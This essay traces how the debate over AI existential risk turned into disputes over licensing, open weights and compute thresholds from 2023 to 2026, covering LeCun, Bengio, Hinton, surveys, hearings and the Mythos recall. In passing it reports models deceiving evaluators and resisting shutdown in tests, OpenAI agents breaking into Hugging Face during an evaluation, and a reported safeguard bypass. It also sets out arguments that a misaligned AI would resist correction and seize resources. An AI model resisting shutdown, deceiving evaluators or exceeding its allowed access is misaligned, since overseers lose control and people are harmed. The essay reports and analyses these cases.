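# How the dispute over AI existential risk became a fight over open weights and regulation

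## The claim that AI could kill everyone, and the terms of the policy debate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. For decades, it was discussed mainly by philosophers, novelists and a few computer scientists. Parliaments took it up in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the dispute over whether the danger is real turned into a dispute over whether developers should need official permission to train very capable models, whether anyone may release such models for free download, and how much computation should trigger legal duties. The risk-focused side thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify special rules for the most capable models. The sceptics think the risk is negligible, or too speculative or distant to justify such rules.

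### Loss of control and misuse

The claim comes in two forms, loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The argument about loss of control starts from how developers build modern AI systems. They choose a measure of success and let an automatic process adjust the system until it scores well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has long argued that this method is dangerous because any measure of success leaves out most of what people care about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) quotes his point that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

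The argument needs two further steps. First, almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no off switch, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would tend to gather resources and resist correction, even without malice. Second, if the system is much better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people would lose a conflict with it. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that human beings consist of useful resources, including "conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more, so a system with other uses for those resources could cause human extinction as a side effect. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower version without a takeover, in which people lose influence over society's institutions one by one.

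In the misuse scenario, people keep control of the AI and use it to kill. The usual example is a model that explains how to make and spread a deadly pathogen and corrects mistakes along the way. It would give a small group an ability that only well-staffed laboratories have had, and one such group among millions of users is enough. Misuse can overlap with loss of control, and the definition of malicious use in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) also covers people who deliberately let uncontrolled AI agents loose. The distinction still matters for policy because misuse depends on who can get access to a model, which bears directly on whether developers should publish their models. A system could escape control inside the company that built it, before any release, and a rule about publication would then come too late.

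Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Yann LeCun, for many years chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that the loss-of-control scenario requires. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, which engineers would have to build in. Risk-focused writers reply that leading models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, a point that AIPI, a think tank that polls American voters, lists among their arguments in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Progress in AI since 2023 has also made it harder for sceptics to base their case on what AI cannot do.

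Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, report the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the danger will not be sudden, so people will see it coming and have time to change course. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while ordinary institutions keep control of it. The standard reply to the misuse argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what search engines, textbooks and existing models already make possible. Many sceptics judge that added danger small, since making a weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions. According to AIPI's summary, opponents of early rules warn that such rules would sacrifice economic gains and lose strategic ground to China.

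### The people, and a third camp

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have come to the opposite conclusion. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and won a Nobel Prize in physics the next year. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, has turned much of his work to safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, goes furthest. He and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

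Personal estimates of the danger are nicknamed p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky above 95%, Bengio at 20% and Hinton at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts Hinton at 50%. LeCun's estimate is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The differing figures for Hinton are a reason to treat such lists with caution. People change their minds (Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023), and some use "doom" to mean extinction while others use it for any permanent loss of power.

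Two other sceptics come up repeatedly in the policy fights. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and teaches at Stanford, once compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that language models lead to general intelligence but has still called for strong regulation, because he thinks unreliable systems in wide use do plenty of harm.

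Marcus is not unusual. Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, divide the field into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The doomsayers are roughly the risk-focused side. The reformers, among them Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Umoja Noble, work on harms that people already suffer: racist policing software, hiring tools that mark down women's résumés, surveillance, and traumatic, badly paid work for contractors in Kenya. They object that talk of extinction distracts regulators from these harms. The warriors speak of national security and the race with China, some from conviction and some, according to Schneier and Sanders, for money.

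The labels are partisan, and Schneier and Sanders say outright that they agree with the reformers. The categories also overlap. The essay places Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, among the warriors, as a businessman whose preferred regulation would burden start-ups, yet in the same year he signed a public warning about extinction. Still, the essay corrects the most misleading part of the two-sided picture of the debate by showing that a reformer can think extinction talk is a distraction and want tougher law than many people who fear extinction.

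### A statement without a policy

The warning that Altman signed came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the other signatories. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, but the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* noted the same day that no Meta executive had.

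That one 22-word sentence was the entire statement. The preamble, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted, was more than twice as long and said the purpose was to open up discussion of risks that people found difficult to raise. Hendrycks told the New York Times that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

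The sentence leaves out every question of policy. It doesn't mention licences, regulators or limits on releasing models, and it contains no call to stop anything, although an open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in training the largest systems. It also gives no probability or date for extinction and no account of how it would happen. A signatory could favour government licensing, free publication of models as a check on concentrated power, or nothing beyond voluntary tests without contradicting it. By August 2024, Hinton and Bengio were supporting a California safety bill, SB 1047, that Altman's company opposed.

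### How far apart the estimates are

Signatures do not show how common the worry is among researchers. To find out, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Each participant received one of three wordings of the extinction question at random, which let the researchers test how much the wording affected the answers. The most general wording asked how probable it is that AI advances end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to that wording and reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

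People usually quote the median, which hides that spread and rests on rough judgements. Another version of the question covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Since that is one of several ways AI could ruin humanity, it cannot be more probable than the general outcome, yet 51% of those who received this version gave it at least 10%, against 47% for the general question. The two groups were separate and the gap is small, so chance may explain it. Still, the answers are too rough for a difference between 5% and 10% to mean much.

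Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the question's framing promotes the idea it is meant to test. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, made a similar complaint and tried another method. In June and July 2024 they asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI, with a final sample of 4,260. Only 3% of the answers named existential risk, and a further 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by careless or improper use (10%) and misinformation (9%). According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what people do with AI once it leaves the laboratory.

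The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is certain to happen. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their survey, 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

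Both surveys predate the models of 2025 and 2026. Newer figures come from a standing panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of a lesser disaster than extinction, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. Some of the disagreement about the danger therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

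The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates from 22 people picked because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates that researchers at the AI companies gave in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, an estimate that depends on policy because it assumes that governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together.

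### One model, from training to release

The rules in dispute attach to particular moments in the making of a model, and an invented example is enough to show them. Suppose a company builds a language model with 400 billion weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. The company feeds in 15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), while an algorithm keeps nudging the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

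6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

One such operation is a FLOP, and the total is the model's training computation. Lawmakers like this figure because a company can estimate it before training begins. A law with a compute threshold imposes duties above a certain total. This model would exceed the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act but not the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047.

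At this stage the model only continues text, so the company fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples until it answers questions and refuses requests such as help with nerve gas. After some testing, the company decides how to release it. If it keeps the model closed, customers can use it only through the company's own service or a licensed host, and the company can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and the company can't recall the copies. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the company's knowledge and fine-tune it again, for example to give legal advice in Swahili or to remove the refusals. People often call such a model open source, even when the developer keeps the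 training data and code private.

Keeping a model's weights private does not completely prevent copying. A rival can send the model a great many questions and train a smaller model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, transfers part of the model's ability without theft of the weights.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model can lose that status without any change to its weights. The example would have counted as one in the middle of 2024 but not by the end of 2026.

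Licensing, liability and disclosure rules would affect an AI company at different points. Under licensing, the company needs official permission before it trains or releases a model, so a regulator has to judge the danger in advance and can refuse. Under liability rules, the company decides for itself but has to pay if a court later holds it responsible for harm. That prospect should encourage care, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. A disclosure rule requires the company to publish or report its safety plans, test results or serious accidents, and otherwise lets it release what it likes. Officials and legislators can agree to such a rule without agreeing on how dangerous the model is, though someone still has to read the reports and act on them.

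## How the argument moved from danger to rules in 2023

In the spring of 2023, most of the public argument about extinction was over whether the danger was real, but policy was already part of it. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause, and Bengio, who signed it, writes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that the pause was also meant to give governments time to set up regulation. By November, some of the same people were arguing about limits on training computation and about whether developers should be free to publish their models.

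### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Some senators readily took up the idea, according to the hearing's printed record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence. He asked whether an agency should be able to revoke an AI company's licence, and Altman said yes. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Graham and three Democrats supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

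Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, pointed out that Congress could make companies label AI-generated images without any licensing scheme. Altman agreed. He wanted licences for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can do, and not for "what these models are capable of today". His proposal therefore depended on a forecast about future AI, though others made similar proposals without relying on that forecast. Gary Marcus guessed at the same hearing that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, but he also wanted an agency, and a safety review like the one for new drugs, because he thought existing systems were unreliable.

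Extinction hardly came up. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, opened with a recording of his voice cloned by software, and talked about disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. He then read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Marcus told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.

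Several of the senators were motivated by regret about social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act on it in time, and Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, did not want to repeat the mistake. Durbin also could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before. But the companies wanted different rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than on the technology itself. GeekWire reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

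### From the Munk Debate to the closed forums

On 22 June, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause, argued for the motion. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), reports a three-point swing against it and declares LeCun and Mitchell the winners. About two-thirds of the audience still supported the motion after the debate, so both sides could cite the result.

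The speakers discussed policy, which the motion did not mention, when the Canadian site The Hub interviewed them before the debate. Tegmark wanted AI companies to persuade a regulator that a system was safe before selling it, as drug companies must. LeCun trusted engineers to stop if they could not make a design safe, citing nuclear-powered cars, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned. Mitchell said it was "great marketing" for a company to call its AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.

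In September, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began a series of closed meetings on AI with executives, researchers, and union and civil-rights leaders. After the first, on 13 September, he told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. As with the extinction statement, participants could agree without specifying what government should do. Six days later, LeCun publicly told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the free exchange of research should extend to "trained models", according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*.

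### The executive order and Bletchley

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required companies training the largest models, defined by the amount of computing used to train them, to notify the government and share their safety test results. It didn't require a licence, and it left developers free to publish weights, though it directed the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing them. Much of the rest dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs. A Wired headline, which the blog post *Civil war in the AI community* (2023) lists among that week's coverage, said the plan "Sounds Scary—but Lacks Bite". Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

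On 1 and 2 November the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, called existential risk a distraction from misinformation and other immediate problems, DailyAI reported. Some American officials and some of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own colleagues thought the Chinese delegation's presence was a risk to national security, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*.

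Governments agreed that the possibility of catastrophe was serious enough to justify reports, tests and further study, which was much less than Altman had proposed in May. Neither the order nor the declaration estimated how likely a catastrophe was.

### LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

LeCun and Bengio had already clashed online in mid-October. LeCun called on AI scientists who trusted the technology to speak up. Bengio answered that nobody yet knew how to design powerful AI safely and that open-source platforms carried their own risks, according to Best of AI's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* (2023). On 24 October, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other academics published a paper on managing AI risks. VentureBeat reported that they wanted companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

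The larger quarrel began on Sunday 29 October, the day before Biden's order, when Tegmark posted on X. He thanked Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for seeing that the arguments for existential risk could not be refuted with "snark and corporate lobbying alone", and he asked LeCun for arguments. The remark about lobbying was pointed, because LeCun worked for Meta. LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying", and that they were attempting regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it regulates. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If their "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, he argued, the real catastrophe would follow, with a small number of companies controlling AI.

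In the longer text of his post, reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, LeCun adds that most academics favoured open research and that "very few" believed the doomsday scenarios. He exaggerated the second point, since nearly half of those who answered the general question in Grace and colleagues' survey that month gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. He also wrote that if regulation killed off open-source AI, companies from the American West Coast and China would control people's "entire digital diet". The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that this prospect kept him up at night, a phrase Bengio had just used in a Canadian newspaper about the risks of AI.

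On 31 October, Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He divided the risks into misuse by bad actors, loss of control over future systems, and present harms such as deepfakes. He described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and access, which confirmed that the dispute was partly about access to models.

Andrew Ng had accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to hurt open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a conspiracy by big technology companies. His reply is a good defense of his own motives but does little to address those of the executives. He also mocked the case for openness, writing, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently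 helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research, open-source code and open-access models.

The word "inadvertently" was a concession, and LeCun made a larger one when he wrote that some of the executives were "genuinely worried about existential risk". He still thought they were wrong and too ready to trust themselves with a technology they would deny to everyone else. He added that he had never used the word "lying", although he had just praised Meta as the one big technology company "not lying about AI existential risk".

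Bengio replied to LeCun in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) on 2 November. He said that nobody, including LeCun, knew that AI was safe, and that it was dangerous to make such claims without strong evidence. He also said they agreed that AI might reach human-level abilities in anywhere from a few years to a few decades. He warned governments not to listen only to technology companies and called the concentration of power the "number two problem" after existential risk.

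Despite the tone of their dispute, LeCun and Bengio both feared that a few companies would control AI. LeCun saw open release as the protection against that. Bengio worried that it would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them.

On 1 November, the first day of the summit, LeCun posted that regulating products was fine, and that it was necessary for driver assistance and other uses where lives depend on the system. He opposed rules on research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". He has kept up the campaign since. In 2026 he gave a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, and *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) praises him for saying that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, probably to get open-source rivals regulated away.

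### How a forecast became a fight over rules

The argument moved from danger to rules without anyone having to change their mind about extinction. The dispute started from a forecast that nobody could check, because the machines in question did not exist, and more tests of GPT-4 would hardly have settled it. LeCun told The Hub in June that asking for safe human-level AI was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. Bengio did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he did not know whether the missing ingredients would take years or decades to find. From much the same ignorance, LeCun concluded that engineers would solve the problem when they came to it, and Bengio concluded that preparation could not wait.

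Officials could not wait for an answer either, because leaving AI unregulated was also a decision, as the senators who regretted their record on social media knew. Once they asked for concrete rules, people could identify which companies each proposal would affect. Licensing the most capable models would burden OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which could afford the lawyers and testing, and smaller firms trying to catch up, which perhaps could not. IBM's alternative would shift the burden towards companies that used AI for risky purposes. A ban on publishing weights would barely affect OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, but it would disrupt Meta's plans. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its Llama models to become a standard platform, as Google's Android is for phones, and to earn money from services around them.

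People then began arguing about motives as well. A senator who cannot judge a forecast about superhuman machines can still ask who profits if Congress believes it. That is a sensible question to ask about a witness, but the answer doesn't change how likely the forecast is. The question also applies to both sides, since Meta stood to gain if there were no rules of the kind that might have helped OpenAI.

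People with other concerns could now join the dispute without holding any view on extinction. Those who worried about competition had a reason to defend open models, and on 31 October Mozilla published a joint statement in favour of openness. People on all sides used China in their arguments. Graham warned Altman in May that no world body would work unless it dealt with China, while Altman thought American control over chips could help set international standards. LeCun predicted that a few companies from China and the American West Coast would control AI if open source lost. States' rights were only a minor issue in 2023. Marcus told the senators that separate rules in Missouri and California might force companies to train separate models, but defenders of the states' powers joined in large numbers only later, when states had passed AI laws and politicians in Washington tried to override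 them.

### Whether business interests started it

One rival account treats the fight over AI rules and the debate about extinction as separate, and it is largely right that companies would have fought over rules anyway. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Montgomery told the Senate that IBM had been asking for years for rules on how AI is used. At the end of June 2023, LeCun and executives from companies such as the Spanish telecoms firm Cellnex signed a letter against the EU's draft, the Lincoln Daily News reported. The draft would have required systems like ChatGPT to disclose AI-generated content and guard against illegal material, duties that have nothing to do with extinction. LeCun was opposing regulation four months before he accused anyone of fear-mongering. By December, The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023)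 described technology leaders who called for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that suited them.

The old debate also continued. LeCun gave much the same reasons for his scepticism in October as in June. In late November he, Hinton, Ng and Tegmark were quarrelling again, joined by Cédric O, a former French minister who worked for the AI start-up Mistral. According to Marcus's *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, they argued about whether deep learning understands anything as well as about regulation.

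But the two arguments were connected. Altman justified licences by what future AI might do. IBM's proposed rules on uses would have dealt with most of the harms Blumenthal listed, but a rule that singles out the most capable models, whatever their use, is hard to explain without some worry like Altman's. Business interests also don't explain the positions of Hinton, who had left Google, or Bengio, who worked at a university and warned governments against relying on companies.

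Commercial conflict would probably have led to a fight over AI rules in 2023 even if nobody had talked about extinction. The fear of extinction made the most capable general-purpose models a new target in that fight and helped bring the subject to heads of government. Officials had been preparing the order and the summit for months, so the late October posts cannot have caused either. More likely, the quarrel intensified because real decisions were close. We can't tell from one year's events how much each cause contributed.

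Observers were already grouping people by their view of openness. *Civil war in the AI community* contrasted pessimists, who wanted closed platforms and regulation, with optimists, who wanted open platforms and no regulation yet. The second description fits LeCun fairly well, although he accepted rules on products. Neither fits Marcus, or Elon Musk, who called AI an existential threat and attacked OpenAI for keeping its models closed.

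## Licensing, mandatory testing and the power to block a model

Altman proposed licences to the Senate in May 2023 without explaining how they would work. Much of the detail came two months later in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper treated licensing as one option among several, suitable only for the riskiest AI work, and warned that requiring licences for the models of the time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

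### How a licence would work

The paper's proposals cover general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon or evading human control through deception. They include models that only might have such capabilities because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and users discover others after release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest starting with models trained using perhaps 10^26 operations or more, a threshold that may have been higher than any developer had reached by then. They admit that their definition is too imprecise to write into law.

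A developer might need a licence to deploy a model or, earlier, to develop one. To get a deployment licence, it would have to show that it had met safety standards before releasing the model widely, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. It would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, check whether people can control it, let outside experts examine it, choose safeguards to match the risk, and keep monitoring it after release. To get a development licence, it might have to show that it could protect the weights from theft, kept a register of safety incidents, and had assessed the risks of a training run before starting it.

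The case for the earlier licence is that a model can do harm before its official release. Someone may steal it, and the company may already be using it internally or testing it on outside workers. American law has a few precedents for regulation at this stage. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government.

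The paper does not specify which agency should judge the applications. This is a large omission because officials who know less than the companies may come to rely on them, which Anderljung and colleagues identify as a route to regulatory capture. They suggest using independent experts and requiring a waiting period before officials can move between the regulator and the firms it regulates.

Refusing a development licence would stop a training run from starting, and refusing a deployment licence would keep a finished model off the market. According to the paper, the likely outcome in many cases is something in between, such as release with extra safeguards. A regulator could also revoke a licence later, as financial regulators can with banks. Revocation would work on a closed model but do little about published weights. This is one reason the paper suggests withholding the weights of potentially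 dangerous frontier models until there is a safe way to release them.

### Howard's reply and the answers to it

On 10 July, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). Unlike many sceptics, he did not base his argument on AI being harmless. He wrote that if progress stalls, licensing will be unnecessary and may give a few firms a protected market, which society can tolerate. He was more worried about what licensing would do if AI became the most powerful technology in history.

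He begins by comparing a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm. A regulator who insists on safety can therefore approve only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while the full model stays inside the company. The few people with access to the weights can study the model, fine-tune it and use it to build better ones, so their lead over everyone else grows. He expects companies and governments that want the same power to steal the weights or build their own model, for the $100 million or so that one like GPT-4 may have cost. He also argues that the board that grants the licences could become the most powerful group in the world.

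Howard also thought governments could not enforce the rules without surveillance. AI is trained on the same kind of chips that people use for computer games, and volunteers could link their machines over the internet to train a model, as they have for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor personal computers. Howard quoted Yo Shavit, who had studied how to build monitoring into chips, calling the policing of citizens' own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit was also one of the 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

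Howard instead wanted governments to regulate how models are used. Anyone who did harm with a model would be liable, anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would protect the places where an attacker could do the most damage, such as chemical laboratories.

In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded that regulation can strengthen established companies even when the regulator is competent, and they proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply. The subsidies would reduce the concentration of power without preventing it. But Howard himself points out that Google's data, its own chips and the use of AI to improve AI favour large companies even without licensing, so licensing should be compared with an industry that would be concentrated anyway. By July 2026, a bill in Congress defined its top class of developer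 as those spending at least $10 billion on AI over three years, a hundred times Howard's estimate of the price of entry.

The white paper objects to relying on rules about use because the users who matter most are hard to regulate. A hospital or a bank will obey a rule about how it may use AI, but a terrorist or a hostile government won't, and suing a terrorist after an epidemic is too late. Howard would answer that this is why society should protect the laboratories and DNA printers a terrorist would need. His opponents agree that companies that make DNA should screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the two sides differ over whether such protection would be enough.

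Arithmetic partly supports Howard's point about gamers. A gaming card that sustains 3 × 10^13 operations a second performs about 10^21 in a year, so 100,000 cards could reach 10^26 in a year if they worked together perfectly. They would not, because machines that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. A licensing agency could therefore watch large data centres and ignore home computers, at least while frontier training needs that much hardware. Some developers would still evade the rule, as with any law. How much that matters depends on the danger. If a single unlicensed model could kill millions, catching most developers would not be enough, so people who fear that outcome have the most reason to take Howard's objection seriously.

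Howard's two main objections are also in tension. If anyone can evade the rules, licensing will not leave power with a few companies. He resolves this by arguing that law-abiding open-source developers would obey, while rich companies and thieves would still have the models. That is coherent, but it requires rules that stop open-source developers without stopping rich companies or thieves.

One of Howard's claims has held up badly. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Testing is a kind of use, so the claim is still true by definition, but it fails as a guide to policy because rules that deal only with products and customers would not have covered what OpenAI was doing. Howard also argued that there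 was plenty of time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%, but progress since then has made that a poor reason to wait.

### The return of the idea in June 2026

The US government did not adopt licensing, and the Commerce Department lost even its scheme for collecting safety test results when Trump revoked Biden's order. In June 2026, the government moved within ten days from a voluntary scheme to forcing a company to withdraw its models.

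On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on the security risks of frontier models. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy analyst, thought the order identified the right problems but made nothing binding.

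Amodei asked for more on 10 June in an essay called "Policy on the AI Exponential". He cited Anthropic's own Mythos model as the best example of the threat to national security and called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The list includes both misuse and loss of control, and automated AI research can matter before a company releases anything.

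Two days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. By Anthropic's account, it ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Mills describes the letter as a requirement to obtain export licences, and says this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights.

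The government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the risk was no different from that of models already on the market, and that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The letter in effect refused Fable 5 a licence, but without the procedure that licensing is supposed to involve. There was no published standard for the model to meet or agreed test for it to pass, and the decision came after it had reached the public. Amodei had asked for a known test before release, but LeCun blamed his "ridiculous fear mongering" for the outcome. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, thought Anthropic had invited such controls but still called the letter a significant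 step towards central control over advanced computing.

American allies also had reason to object, because they were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems and lost access without warning. A week earlier, the Trump administration had insisted in a national security memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security noted that the government had now made Anthropic cut off allies in a way that the memorandum forbids suppliers to cut off the United States. Howard's warning about a powerful licensing board therefore looks less abstract than it did in 2023, although the government acted under export law and no licensing board existed.

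### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several ways to give the government a more orderly power to stop a model. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

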